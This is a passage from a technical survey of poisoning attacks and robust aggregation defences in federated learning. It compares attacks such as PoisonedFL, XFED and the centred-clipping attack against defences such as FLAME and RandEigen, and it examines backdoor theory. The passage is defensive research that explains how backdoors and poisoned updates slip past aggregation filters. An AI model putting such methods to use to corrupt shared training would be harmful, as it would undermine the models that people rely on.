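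The reversed average does well by this measure. Honest clients train to lower the loss, so the reverse of their average update points roughly towards higher loss, and early in training it should be nearly as good as PGA. Late in training, the honest updates mostly reflect differences between clients, so their average is a poor guide to where the loss rises. PGA can still find a steep direction then because it takes several steps.

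This reasoning covers only a single round, and the CIFAR-10 results are a reason not to rely on it too much. There, the standard deviations were the best of the three fixed directions against most rules, although they ignore the loss. This is probably partly because the median and the trimmed mean tolerate larger shifts in weights on which honest clients disagree, and this direction shifts those weights the most. A norm bound gives it no such advantage, because the bound limits the length of the update regardless of which weights change. The other likely reason is that small shifts add up when the attacker pushes in the same direction every round. This also applies under a norm bound, so PGA could lose some of its advantage there if its direction changes from one round to the next.

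## Defences that passed early tests and failed later ones

After the attacks on Krum and the trimmed mean, researchers proposed defences that use more information. Some compare each update with those from earlier rounds, and others group updates by angle or distance. Most did well against the attacks their designers tried, but later attacks targeted the assumptions behind these defences.

### Centred clipping

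A norm bound clips each update towards zero. Centred clipping, which Karimireddy, He and Jaggi proposed in 2021, clips towards the combined update from the previous round, called the reference. Clients send momentum, a running average of their gradients:

mᵢ(t) = β · mᵢ(t − 1) + (1 − β) · gᵢ(t)

Here gᵢ(t) is client i's new gradient, and β, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the past keeps. With r as the reference, the server replaces each momentum mᵢ with

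r + min(1, τ / ‖mᵢ − r‖) · (mᵢ − r)

and averages the results. A momentum within τ of the reference passes unchanged, and the server pulls a more distant one back to distance τ. Averaging over time also removes some of the noise in honest gradients, so honest clients differ less and an attacker has less room to hide.

This combination withstood *A Little Is Enough* and the attack from *Fall of Empires*, which sends a scaled-down copy of the honest average with its sign reversed. According to *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues, 2022), both attacks fail because they start from the current honest average, while the server clips around the previous round's result. A step that helps training therefore takes up part of the distance that clipping allows the attacker.

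Suppose the clipping threshold τ is 1, the honest average lies 2 units from the reference, and the attacker adds a harmful shift of 1 unit to the honest average, at right angles to the line between the two. The malicious update is then about 2.24 units from the reference, and clipping reduces it to a harmful shift of 0.45 and a useful step of 0.89 towards the honest average. If the attacker adds the same shift to the reference instead, the update is only 1 unit away, so clipping doesn't reduce it.

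An attacker who knows the server's learning rate can calculate the reference from two successive global models. The attack by Özfatura and colleagues starts from the reference and adds a shift at right angles to the recent direction of training. Momentum, which was meant to help the defence, makes that direction change slowly, so the shifts point almost the same way every round. The shifts also move the reference that the server will use next.

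An angle filter might not catch this, because the malicious updates can be closer in direction to the reference than the honest ones are. In one test with β = 0.9, the malicious updates had an average cosine similarity of 0.77 with the reference, against 0.2 for the honest average.

With five malicious clients out of 25 and similar data on every client, the attack reduced accuracy by nearly 35% on CIFAR-10 and by 40% on CIFAR-100, a harder version with 100 classes. Both results used β = 0.99, which centred clipping's designers recommended. On Fashion-MNIST, the loss was 5% to 7% with similar data and almost 20% with heterogeneous data. Centred clipping with momentum and τ = 1 was still the best of the existing rules in that heterogeneous test.

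Özfatura and colleagues then proposed their own defence, sequential centred clipping, which makes the reference harder to predict. The server divides the clients into groups, clips one group's average at a time and uses each result as the reference for the next group. This brought accuracy back close to normal. However, the main experiments used the same attacks as before, none of which was built for a changing reference. Centred clipping had also looked safe when tested against attacks that were not designed for it.

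### FLAME, MDAM and FLDetector

In *A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) attacked three defences that filter out suspicious clients.

FLAME defends against backdoors by shortening updates longer than the median, grouping the updates by the angles between them, and averaging the group that contains more than half of the clients' updates. It relies on backdoored updates differing noticeably from honest ones in length or direction.

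MDAM combines momentum with a distance filter. If the server expects f malicious clients among n, it averages the n − f momenta with the smallest maximum distance between any two. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* introduced MDAM and tested it against four attacks, including sign flipping and label flipping.

FLDetector predicts each client's next update from its previous update and the recent change in the global model. Clients whose updates repeatedly differ from the predictions get high suspicion scores, and the server removes them. This works only if malicious clients are less predictable than honest ones.

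Yang and colleagues report that the untargeted attack from *Manipulating the Byzantine* failed against all three defences. They then built a backdoor attack on the same principle, in which the attacker starts with a boosted backdoor update and mixes in the average honest update until the mixture passes the distance test used in Min-Max. A filter that rejected this mixture based on distance would have to reject honest clients too.

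Against FLAME, the attack uses angles instead of distances. PGD keeps the update within the length limit but does not stop it from pointing in a suspicious direction.

The table gives the percentage of inputs on which the backdoor worked. The first number is for an earlier attack that splits the trigger among several clients, and the second is for the new attack when the attacker knows the defence and sees the honest updates. FLDetector has only one number, for an attacker who doesn't know the defence or see the honest updates.

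| Defence | Malicious share | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | FEMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 2% | 2 → 61 | 3 → 65 | 20 → 64 |
| FLAME | 10% | 1 → 95 | 18 → 79 | 31 → 92 |
| MDAM | 5% | 1 → 1 | 3 → 14 | 24 → 30 |
| MDAM | 10% | 1 → 1 | 3 → 67 | 43 → 83 |
| MDAM | 20% | 1 → 99 | 5 → 81 | 68 → 89 |
| FLDetector | 10% | 99 | 72 | 63 |

FLAME failed even when few clients were malicious. Knowing the defence helped the attacker but wasn't essential. With 10% malicious clients on Fashion-MNIST, an attacker who knew neither the defence's rule nor the honest clients' updates still reached 77%.

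MDAM did better, stopping every version of the attack on Fashion-MNIST when 5% or 10% of clients were malicious and failing only at 20%. Momentum also reduced the backdoor's success rate on CIFAR-10 with 20% malicious clients, from 91% without momentum to 81% with β = 0.9 and 71% with β = 0.99.

The claim that these defences had resisted the older attack needs some caution, because the two attacks differ in goal as well as method. The older one tried to lower accuracy, and the new one plants a backdoor. Xie and colleagues also got a very different result for FLDetector, whose error on MNIST rose from 5% to 95% under Min-Max and to almost 100% under Min-Sum, two attacks from the same paper as the older one.

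In those tests, the server removed the clients that FLDetector flagged and then retrained with the coordinate-wise median. The median alone had an error of only 9% under Min-Max and 6% under Min-Sum. FLDetector had probably flagged so many honest clients that the attackers became a majority of those left.

Yang and colleagues also report breaking centred clipping, but the defence they describe clips every update around zero, which is an ordinary norm bound. With a bound of 10 and 10% of clients malicious, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 66% to 11%. On Fashion-MNIST, a bound of 0.1 kept accuracy at 73% or higher even with 20% of clients malicious, compared with 81% without an attack. On CIFAR-10, the same bound was so tight that the model reached only 12% accuracy without an attack.

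### PoisonedFL and the steady push

Nearly all of these defences rely on the assumption that weakening an attack in each round is enough. The PoisonedFL attack exploits this by pushing the model in the same random direction throughout training.

Its fake clients have to send updates that look ordinary without seeing an honest one. They take the last change in the global model, subtract an estimate of their own contribution, and copy the relative sizes of what remains. When honest clients change a weight a lot, the fake clients do too, but in the attacker's chosen direction. The fake clients also count how many weights have moved in the chosen direction, and they shrink their updates if the count is close to half. About half the weights would move that way by chance if the server were discarding the fake updates.

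Xie and colleagues added 240 fake clients to 1,200 genuine ones. They describe this as 20% fake clients, which is the ratio of fake to genuine clients, but the fake ones made up 17% of the total. The table shows error rates in per cent without an attack, under the strongest of seven earlier attacks, and under PoisonedFL. Random guessing gives an error rate of 90% on CIFAR-10 and 99% on Purchase.

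| Defence | CIFAR-10 | Purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 34.8 / 45.0 / 90.0 | 11.1 / 17.0 / 73.6 |
| Median | 34.5 / 61.0 / 90.0 | 16.7 / 50.2 / 70.5 |
| Trimmed mean | 34.7 / 67.7 / 90.0 | 8.4 / 70.0 / 53.9 |
| Norm bound | 35.0 / 90.0 / 90.0 | 8.3 / 26.0 / 70.7 |
| FLTrust | 34.8 / 46.5 / 88.8 | 21.5 / 65.2 / 67.3 |
| FLAME | 37.5 / 43.3 / 80.1 | 12.3 / 22.5 / 28.1 |
| FLCert | 37.9 / 61.6 / 90.0 | 18.3 / 40.1 / 43.6 |
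| FLDetector | 34.5 / 90.0 / 90.0 | 16.7 / 100.0 / 99.4 |

FLTrust needs a small, clean dataset on the server. The server trains on it and gives more weight to client updates that point in a similar direction to its own update. FLCert splits the clients into groups, trains a separate model with each group and combines the models' predictions by vote.

On the Purchase dataset, the filters Multi-Krum and FLAME let through only 32% and 44% of the fake updates, but those that got through all pushed the model in the same direction. FLTrust gave fake and honest updates almost the same average weight, 0.008 and 0.007. FLDetector, which looks for erratic clients, classified every fake client as honest.

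The defences described here as "broken" failed to widely varying degrees. FLAME still classified 72% of Purchase inputs correctly, while plain averaging ended up no more accurate than guessing. An earlier fake-client attack had already defeated the norm bound on CIFAR-10. Multi-Krum and FLAME withstood Xie and colleagues' attack on CIFAR-10 when the share of fake clients was reduced to 5%.

### Is consistency the cause?

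Xie and colleagues attribute the weakness of earlier attacks to updates that cancel out from round to round, but they measured this for only two of those attacks. The explanation doesn't fit *A Little Is Enough*, which did little damage in most of their tests even though it pushes in a steady direction. Özfatura and colleagues found that its shifts in successive rounds had an average cosine similarity of 0.94 without momentum and 0.995 with β = 0.9. The more likely reason for its weakness is the small size of its shifts, since Xie and colleagues moved each weight by only 0.74 standard deviations.

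A smaller experiment by Özfatura and colleagues isolates the effect better. They ran *A Little Is Enough* against the trimmed mean and reversed the direction of the shift every second round without changing its size. The attack normally succeeds against this rule, but with the alternating direction the model trained as if there were no attack. A steady direction was therefore necessary for that attack to work, though the results of Xie and colleagues suggest it isn't sufficient.

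Neither group tested PGD, so the following is inference. A backdoor attacker probably loses little by restarting PGD each round. The attacker's goal stays the same, and honest training tends to undo the same change each time, so successive updates should point in similar directions.

PGA is more exposed. At a minimum of the loss, moving either way along the direction of greatest curvature raises the loss by the same amount, so small random differences decide which way the ascent goes. If an earlier attack has moved the model to one side, the gradient there points further that way, and the next ascent will tend to continue in that direction. But if honest clients bring the model back to the minimum first, the direction is close to random again, and the next attack may cancel the previous one.

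PGA should keep the most consistent direction when malicious clients take part in every round, and the least consistent when they rarely take part. A server that withstands PGA may still be vulnerable to the same number of clients sending updates in a fixed direction, without using a gradient.

### Attackers who do not communicate

Most strong attacks have the malicious clients send identical or nearly identical updates, which requires them to communicate. The attack in *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) doesn't require communication between them. Each malicious client trains honestly on its own data, then adds a vector to its update that points in the opposite direction. It chooses the size of this vector based on how far the global model has moved in past rounds. It needs no information about the defence or the other clients.

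The pushes can add up without coordination because clients with similar data produce similar honest updates, so the reversed updates are similar too. Clients had similar data in five of the six datasets in the main tests. In a separate test on Purchase, the attack remained effective as clients' data became less similar, although it reduced accuracy by fewer points, partly because the model was less accurate to begin with.

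With 20% of clients malicious, the XFED attack reduced accuracy under FLAME by 79 percentage points on MNIST and 68 on CIFAR-10. Under Multi-Krum, accuracy fell by 12.5 points on MNIST and 22 on CIFAR-10. The attack also worked in a simulation with 50,000 clients, 500 of which took part in each round, where it reduced accuracy under FLAME by 68 points on handwritten characters.

FLTrust lost 2 to 9 points to XFED in every setting, and no more than about 12 to any other attack in the comparison. Mouri and colleagues recommend it where the server can collect a small trusted dataset. The dataset has to be representative, though. Accuracy on Purchase fell from 73.9% to 61.9% as they skewed the trusted dataset's mix of classes. None of the attacks was designed for FLTrust, so the comparison was not an adaptive test.

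Mouri and colleagues also reran PoisonedFL and got very different results from those Xie and colleagues had originally reported. On MNIST, the attack lowered accuracy by 3.6 points under FLAME and 7.2 under FLTrust, whereas Xie and colleagues had measured error rates of about 89% for both. Training time may explain part of the gap, since the attack's steady push needs many rounds to build up. On Fashion-MNIST, for example, Mouri and colleagues trained for 250 rounds and Xie and colleagues for 6,000.

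### Harm from inside the accepted region

A filter accepts updates within some region, and its designers hope that those updates are harmless. *Good Gradients Poison Your Model* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, AAAI 2026) presents BAPerturb, an attack that exploits this assumption. The paper sorts defences into those that reject everything outside the region and those that gradually reduce an update's weight at its edge. The attacker estimates the region's centre from the server's last update, picks an update near the edge to suit the type of defence, and reverses the sign of some of its entries.

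One paper tested 13 aggregation rules with 1,000 or more clients. On CIFAR-10, the attack raised the error to 84% under the median and to 90% under the trimmed mean and the geometric median. The error was much lower under FLAME (18%) and RoseAgg (20%), a newer rule that gives suspicious updates less weight. The paper doesn't give the share of malicious clients behind these figures, so it's hard to say how demanding the test was.

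On Fashion-MNIST, some defences did worse than plain averaging, which has no defence and ended with an error of 32%. Bulyan's error reached 85%. FLDetector failed on all three datasets, with errors of at least 90%. On CIFAR-10, random noise had the same effect on FLDetector, so its failure there is weak evidence of the new attack's strength.

FLAME's good result also depended on the attack. FedPerturb, a 2023 attack that changes only a few carefully chosen weights, raised the error under FLAME to 77% on CIFAR-10.

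### EnCAgg, a defence from 2026

*EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the server can identify at least two honest clients. The server compares updates only along the two directions in which they vary most. It groups nearby updates, using the distance between two known honest clients to decide what counts as near, and keeps the group that belongs with those clients. A small neural network generates artificial points around the edge of this group, so that honest clients with unusual data can join it in a second round of grouping. The server averages only the real updates.

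EnCAgg doesn't need an honest majority, because the known honest clients identify the right group. With 60% of clients malicious, it kept about 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under *A Little Is Enough* and Min-Max, while every other defence in the comparison was at about 20% or lower. The only other published attack in the tests was UA-FedRec, which was designed for news recommendation.

Zhang and colleagues also designed an adaptive attack, which many defence papers leave out. The malicious update resembles honest updates along the two directions the server examines and causes damage along the others. With 20 clients, updates can vary in at most 19 independent directions, so the server may ignore 17 of them. EnCAgg still reached 97.5% accuracy with 10% malicious clients and 94.7% with 60%.

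The attack has limited success because the malicious clients can't make the hidden part of their updates too large. If they do, it becomes one of the two directions of greatest variation and is visible to the server.

But the test may also have been mild. Under the same attack, plain averaging kept 73% accuracy with 60% of clients malicious, although a single malicious client can set an undefended average to any value. The attacker used only updates that EnCAgg might accept, so this result leaves open whether a stronger attack exists. An obvious attack to try would be a small hidden shift repeated in the same direction every round, and Zhang and colleagues tested neither PoisonedFL nor XFED.

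### What the breaks prove

A successful attack shows that a defence is unsafe under the conditions tested. It is weaker evidence about other conditions, as FLAME's results on CIFAR-10 show.

| Test | FLAME resisted | FLAME failed |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, 10% malicious | Split-trigger backdoor: 18% success | Backdoor built for FLAME: 79% success |
| Xie and colleagues, 17% malicious | *A Little Is Enough*: error 35%, against 38% without attack | PoisonedFL: error 80% |
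| Mouri and colleagues, 20% malicious | PoisonedFL: 9 points lost | XFED: 68 points lost; *A Little Is Enough*: 62 points lost |
| Zhao and colleagues, share not given | BAPerturb: error 18% | FedPerturb: error 77% |

PoisonedFL and *A Little Is Enough* each appear in both columns. The tests differed in number of clients, length of training, network and code, and any of these differences could have changed the outcome. Surviving an attack in one test is therefore weak evidence that a defence will survive the same attack in a new system.

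The number of broken defences may make the field look more hopeless than it is, because attacks that beat no defences usually aren't published. The teams that propose attacks also choose the defences, the settings and the strength of the older attacks they compare against. Several of the eight defences in the PoisonedFL tests, such as the median and the trimmed mean, were already known to be weak.

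Many of the largest losses also required a large share of malicious clients, usually 10% to 20%. FLAME is the main exception, with a backdoor success rate above 60% when only 2% of clients were malicious. Some other defences kept much of their value below the 10% to 20% range. A rule that forces an attacker to control a tenth of all clients instead of just one is useful even if it fails beyond that point.

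No defence in these studies withstood an independent adaptive test in every setting. MDAM came closest. Yang and colleagues knew how MDAM worked and gave their attacker access to every honest update. With a tenth of the clients malicious, the backdoor succeeded only 1% of the time on Fashion-MNIST, but 67% of the time on CIFAR-10.

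## Guarantees against every attack, and their limits

A test of a defence covers only the attacks it includes, while a proof can cover every update that malicious clients could send. Several aggregation rules have such proofs, including Krum and the trimmed mean, which attackers have repeatedly defeated. The proofs don't rule this out because they only limit how far the aggregate can be from the average of the honest clients' updates, and an attacker can often do harm within that limit.

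### A bound on the error

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, define robust averaging as follows. Suppose n clients send updates and at most f of them are malicious, where f is less than n/2. An aggregation rule R is (f, κ)-robust if, for any updates Δ₁, …, Δₙ and every set S of n − f clients,

‖R(Δ₁, …, Δₙ) − Δ̄‖² ≤ κ · (1 / (n − f)) · Σ ‖Δᵢ − Δ̄‖²,

where Δ̄ is the average update in S and the sum runs over the clients in S. In words, the squared error is at most κ times the variance of the honest updates. The server doesn't know which clients are honest, so the inequality has to hold for every group that might be the honest one.

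In the earlier example of ten clients and one weight, the eight honest updates average 1.0, with a variance of 0.0525. The trimmed mean is 0.9 if both attackers send very low values and 1.1 if both send very high ones. Raising a client's value can never lower the trimmed mean, so it stays between 0.9 and 1.1 whatever the attackers send. The error is therefore at most 0.1, and the squared error is at most about 0.19 times the variance.

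No rule can make κ arbitrarily small. Suppose eight of ten clients send 0 and two send 1. If the two that sent 1 are malicious, the honest clients have zero variance, so the rule has to return 0. But the malicious clients might instead be two of those that sent 0. The server receives the same ten numbers, so the rule still returns 0. The honest average is now 0.25 and the honest variance is 0.1875, so the squared error is one third of the variance. By the same argument, for general n and f, κ is at least r = f / (n − 2f), which grows without limit as f approaches half of n.

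The table gives the values of κ that Allouah and colleagues derived, leaving out constant factors, and works them out for 100 clients.

| Rule | κ, up to a constant | 1 malicious | 10 malicious | 40 malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower limit for any rule | r | 0.01 | 0.13 | 2 |
| Trimmed mean | r(1 + r) | 0.01 | 0.14 | 6 |
| Krum | 1 + r | 1.01 | 1.13 | 3 |
| Median, geometric median | (1 + r)² | 1.02 | 1.27 | 9 |

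With few attackers, the trimmed mean comes close to the lower limit. The other three rules have a κ of about 1 even with a single attacker, because they return something near the middle of the updates, which can differ from the average even without an attack.

To fix this, Allouah and colleagues add a step before aggregation called nearest neighbour mixing, which replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates closest to it, including itself. If the two attackers in the ten-client example send −100, each honest update becomes the average of all eight honest updates, which is 1.0, and the median or Krum then returns 1.0. Malicious updates closer to the honest ones would still enter some of these averages. With mixing, Krum and both medians reach a κ of order f/n, which is the best possible order when attackers are few.

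### When honest clients differ

A small κ doesn't help much if the honest updates are far apart. Allouah and colleagues measure heterogeneity by a number G, where G² is the largest value that the variance of the honest clients' gradients can take at any setting of the weights. They then analyse training in which each client sends the gradient over all its data in every round. Let F be the average honest loss, F* its lowest value, and C a limit on how quickly the gradients change. After T rounds with a robust rule, the chosen model ŵ satisfies

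‖∇F(ŵ)‖² ≤ 4κG² + 4C · (F(w₀) − F*) / T.

The last term shrinks towards zero as training continues, but the term 4κG² does not. No other algorithm can avoid an error of this kind, and in the worst case the squared gradient that remains is at least of order (f/n) · G². This is because, as in the example with eight zeros and two ones, the server can't tell from the updates whether two clients who disagree with the rest are lying or hold unusual data that the model should learn from.

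For Krum and the medians, κ is above 1, so the guarantee allows a gradient longer than 2G. This is a weak guarantee, since G is roughly the distance between a client's gradient and the average. A model whose average gradient is already shorter than 2G meets the bound before any training. Even the best bound limits only the gradient of the loss, and a short gradient does not guarantee high accuracy.

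The analysis also assumes a different setting from ordinary federated learning, in which clients take many local steps on small batches and the server draws a new group of clients each round. Allouah and colleagues proved a version for random batches, with clients sending momentum, but it holds only on average over the random choice of batches.

### The number of weights

Suppose the ten-client example repeats itself in each of a million weights, and the attackers shift the trimmed mean by 0.1 in every one. The total error has length 0.1 × √1,000,000 = 100. This is moderate by the definition above, since an honest update is typically about 229 from the honest average. But if the honest values vary independently from weight to weight, the honest updates vary by only about 0.23 along any single direction fixed in advance. The attackers' error, whose direction they choose, is hundreds of times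 larger than that.

Lee, Kolluri and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator*, therefore use a stricter measure, which compares the error with the standard deviation of honest updates in the direction where they vary most. By this measure, the guaranteed error bounds for the median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median grow with √d, where d is the number of weights. For a network with 2¹⁸ weights (about 262,000), √d is 512.

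This overstates the problem when there are far more weights than clients. The updates of 92 honest clients can vary in at most 91 independent directions, so their total variance is at most 91 times the variance in the direction where they vary most. The penalty for using total variance is therefore at most √91, about 9.5, however many weights the model has.

### Filtering along the widest direction

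Spectral filters avoid the growth with √d by looking for the variance that attackers add. To move the average by 1, a tenth of the clients have to send updates about 10 away from the rest, which adds roughly 0.1 × 10² = 10 to the variance in that direction. A filter finds the direction in which the updates vary most and measures how far each update is from the mean along it. It removes updates with a probability proportional to that distance, scaled so that the furthest one is always removed. It then repeats this, because attackers can spread their updates over several directions.

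Older filters stopped when the largest variance fell below a threshold, which the server had to estimate from clean updates. They also worked with the covariance matrix, which has d² entries for d weights, or about 69 billion for 2¹⁸ weights, so practical versions split the update into chunks of 1,000 weights and filtered each chunk separately. An attack called HiDRA places malicious updates just under the threshold in every chunk, so that many small errors add up to a large one.

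RandEigen, the filter that Lee and colleagues propose, needs neither chunks nor a threshold. It compresses each update, in this case to about 1,250 numbers, using a random projection that roughly preserves distances. It then searches for the direction in which the compressed updates vary most, and normally stops when the largest variance no longer changes. Its running time grows almost in proportion to input size. In the image tests it took 2 to 3 seconds per round, compared with 32 to 42 seconds for the older filters and less than a hundredth of a second for plain averaging.

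Lee and colleagues tested it with 20% of clients malicious. The table shows accuracy in per cent for attacks meant to lower it.

| Data and attack | No defence | Older filters | RandEigen |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, HiDRA | 10.0 | 9.8 and 10.0 | 93.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, HiDRA | 8.8 | 10.1 and 10.5 | 76.8 |
| Film reviews, HiDRA | 44.8 | 43.7 and 47.1 | 92.7 |
| MNIST, Fang attack | 14.7 | 94.1 and 93.8 | 94.1 |
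| Fashion-MNIST, Fang attack | 12.3 | 78.0 and 78.4 | 77.8 |

Without an attack, RandEigen did not lower accuracy on the two image tasks and lowered it by about 2 points on the film reviews. It cut the success rate of a backdoor in the language model from 100% to 7%, and the rates of the image backdoors from 20–35% to 3–14%. The older filters did about as well against these backdoors and the Fang attack. One of them cut the success rate of a targeted attack from 100% to 30%, while the other filter and RandEigen both cut it to 10%. RandEigen kept working until about a third of the clients were malicious.

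These are good results, but HiDRA was built to beat thresholds and chunks, and RandEigen has neither, so this was not an adaptive test of RandEigen. None of the attacks in the main comparison was designed for RandEigen's stopping rule. The comparison also left out the median and the trimmed mean, so it does not show how much the stricter guarantee helps in practice.

The guarantee itself is looser than the phrase "near-optimal" suggests. It covers malicious shares ε up to 1/12, well below the 20% in the tests, and limits the expected error to

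√20 · (2/ε + 2)

times the honest standard deviation in the widest direction. With 8% malicious clients, that is about 121 standard deviations. Oddly, the bound gets worse as attackers become fewer, reaching about 903 at 1%. This must come from the method of proof, since removing attackers cannot make a server's task harder. For 100 clients, eight of them malicious, the table of κ values gives the trimmed mean a bound of about 3 standard deviations times the square root of the omitted constant. That constant would have to exceed 1,500 for RandEigen to have the better guarantee. Its theoretical advantage appears only when a very large number of clients take part in each round.

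The random projection leaves a further gap in the guarantee. For a model with 2¹⁸ weights, the proof guarantees only about a 52% probability that the projection changes a given update's chance of removal by less than 0.11. For the language model, which has 2²⁷ weights, that probability is 88%.

### Rules that forget the previous round

Everything so far concerns one round at a time. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) proved in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* that considering each round separately is a weakness in itself, even when all honest clients draw their data from the same distribution.

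For example, suppose 100 clients train a model with one weight w. In one scenario, 90 honest clients compute the gradient w, so the best weight is 0, and ten attackers always report w − 1. In another scenario, no client is malicious, but noisy data give each client a one in ten chance of computing w − 1 instead of w in any round. The average gradient is then w − 0.1, so the best weight is 0.1.

In both scenarios the server receives about 90 reports of w and ten of w − 1. A rule that ignores earlier rounds must treat them the same way, so it is wrong in at least one of them. The median leads to 0, which is wrong when there are no attackers, while the average leads to 0.1, which is wrong when there are some. More rounds do not help, because the server receives the same pattern of reports each time.

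The general result applies to any algorithm whose output stays the same if someone shuffles the clients' identities in each round. That includes Krum, the medians, the trimmed mean and Bulyan. With a malicious share δ, gradient noise of variance σ² and a loss of curvature μ, there is always a problem on which the final loss stays above the minimum by at least the order of

δσ² / μ.

Karimireddy and colleagues write in their introduction that robust rules without memory can be made to diverge. Their theorem proves a weaker result, that the error never disappears and grows without limit only as the curvature approaches zero. In their experiments, the *A Little Is Enough* attack clearly reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy under every robust rule without memory that they tried, including their own centred clipping.

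They also showed that aggregation rules can do damage without any attacker. On a version of MNIST in which half the images showed one digit, a quarter showed another, and so on, models trained with Krum or either median learned only the two most common digits.

The two scenarios differ in who sends w − 1. The attackers are the same ten clients in every round, whereas noise affects different clients each time. Momentum makes this difference easier to detect because it averages each client's gradients over time. With β = 0.9, the noise in an honest client's report falls from a standard deviation of 0.3 to about 0.07, while the attackers still differ from honest clients by 1 if they keep sending w − 1. The attackers then have to make smaller changes or stand out. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that training converges when the server combines momentum with a suitably robust rule.

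The averaging has to happen at each client. Özfatura and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that momentum applied to the global model does not give the same protection. By then the server has combined the clients' updates and can no longer compare them. Özfatura and colleagues' attack later defeated centred clipping with client momentum, so the theoretical guarantee of convergence did not prevent large losses of accuracy in practice.

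Momentum also works only if the same clients are malicious in every round. If different clients can be malicious each round, the lower bound applies to every algorithm, with or without memory. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering participants in advance, so that an attacker cannot keep returning under new names. Registration would not keep the running averages up to date in large systems. When a server draws 30 of 3,383 clients per round, each client takes part about once in 113 rounds, so most of its running average comes from gradients of much older models. Where clients hold different data, averaging over time removes noise but not the lasting differences between clients, so the error from heterogeneity remains.

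### From adversarial examples to backdoors

*Attack of the Tails* argues instead that some backdoors are unavoidable. The argument is based on the theorem mentioned earlier, in which Wang and colleagues turn adversarial examples (inputs changed slightly to fool the model) into a change to one layer's weights.

Let W be the weights of one layer in a fully connected network, and let a(x) be the values that enter this layer when the network receives input x. Suppose that adding a small change e to a backdoor input x makes the network give the attacker's answer. The attacker wants new weights W′ such that

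- W′a(x) = W a(x) for every ordinary example, so that nothing changes there
- W′a(x) = W a(x + e) for every backdoor example, so that the later layers receive exactly what the adversarial example would have produced.

These are linear equations in W′. They have a solution if the vectors a(x) of all the examples are linearly independent, or in other words if the activation matrix, which has one row per example, has full row rank. If no layer's weight matrix has a norm above 1, the smallest solution satisfies

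‖W′ − W‖ ≤ ε√k / ρ,

where ε limits the length of the input changes, k is the number of backdoor examples and ρ is the smallest singular value of the activation matrix. For the 784 training images of Southwest planes, √k is 28. The size is the useful part of the result. Large networks can memorise arbitrary labels anyway, so it is no surprise that some weights with the backdoor exist.

The rank condition is very hard to meet. A matrix cannot have more independent rows than columns, so the layer needs at least as many inputs as there are examples. In the network that Wang and colleagues attacked on CIFAR-10, the last layer has 512 inputs, while the dataset has 50,000 training images. A NeurIPS reviewer of their paper pointed out that activations in real networks are strongly correlated and usually have much lower rank, which would make the bound vacuous. Even if the rank is full, two similar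 images produce similar rows, so ρ is close to zero and the permitted weight change becomes very large.

A model that fails the condition may still be vulnerable, because the theorem requires ordinary images to keep their exact activations, while an attacker only needs them to keep their class. Wang and colleagues conclude that defending against backdoors is at least as hard as defending against adversarial examples, but their proof supports this only where the condition holds. The proof also doesn't establish whether an attacker can steer the global model to W′ through the server's aggregation rule.

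### How hard backdoors are to find

Wang and colleagues also proved that detecting backdoors is NP-hard. They assume the defender has the trained network and a function that gives the correct answer for every input, and must determine whether the two ever differ. They convert any formula in the logic problem 3-SAT into a small network that outputs zero on every input unless some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula. If the correct answer is always zero, any nonzero output counts as a backdoor, so detecting one means determining whether the formula can be satisfied. No known method does this in polynomial time for all formulas.

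NP-hardness makes a fast method that works on every possible network very unlikely, but it is a worst-case result. The networks in the proof encode logic puzzles, and training on photographs need not produce anything like them. The problem's definition of a backdoor also includes any difference from the correct function, even harmless errors on inputs that nobody will ever use. A defender who looks for a particular kind of trigger has an easier task.

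Another of their propositions concerns defenders who search with gradients. It states that if inputs are uniformly distributed over [0, 1]ⁿ, where n is now the number of input values, two networks can agree everywhere except in an extremely small region, and their gradients outside it give no hint of where it is. The construction uses two single-neuron networks,

f(x) = max(x̄ − 1, 0) and g(x) = max(x̄ − ½, 0),

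where x̄ is the average of the input values. The network f is zero for every input, and g is positive only where x̄ exceeds ½.

But that region is not small, because by symmetry half of all inputs have an average above ½. The preprint's appendix cites Hoeffding's inequality to put the region's probability at no more than e^(−n/2). That inequality limits how often an average exceeds its expected value by a given margin. Here the margin is zero, so the inequality gives no useful limit.

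Raising the threshold from ½ to ¾ repairs the error. The margin is then ¼ and the probability is at most e^(−n/8), or about 3 × 10⁻⁴³ for an image of 784 pixels. The two networks still differ when every input is 1, so the proposition is true. In the conference version, Wang and colleagues call the region "vanishingly small" instead of exponentially small and leave the construction out of the main text.

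Even the corrected result has little bearing on real detectors. Reviewers questioned the use of a uniform distribution and whether the rare images in the experiments belong to regions that small. Uniformly random pixels look like static, so a region they almost never fall in can still contain ordinary photographs. A defender who can read the weights of g would also find this backdoor immediately by setting all the inputs to 1.

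### A small error can still carry a backdoor

The more practical obstacle is that the guarantees don't measure whether a model has a backdoor. A bound on the aggregate's error limits the size of that error but not its direction, which the attacker can choose. The convergence results limit the gradient of the honest clients' average loss, and rare inputs barely affect that loss. Suppose one honest example in 100,000 is the kind the attacker targets, and the backdoor raises the model's loss on such examples from almost 0 to 10. Then the average honest loss rises by 0.0001. If no honest client has such examples, the loss need not rise at all, and a model with the backdoor can satisfy the guarantee as well as a model without it.

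Small errors in the same direction also add up over the rounds, as they did under tight norm bounds, because honest training does little to undo changes that affect only rare inputs.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that RandEigen has this gap, since an attack might reach its goal without biasing any single step by much. Two older rules, Krum and the geometric median, both meet the definition of robustness given above, but the PGD backdoors that Wang and colleagues aimed at rare inputs got past both.

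## How to test a defence against an attacker who knows it

A defence that survives weak attacks may still be easy to break, so a useful test needs an attacker who knows the defence and adapts to it. Researchers who study inputs altered to fool a model reached this conclusion after many of their own defences failed. Surveys have since found many of the same mistakes in tests of federated learning defences.

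### What the attacker should know

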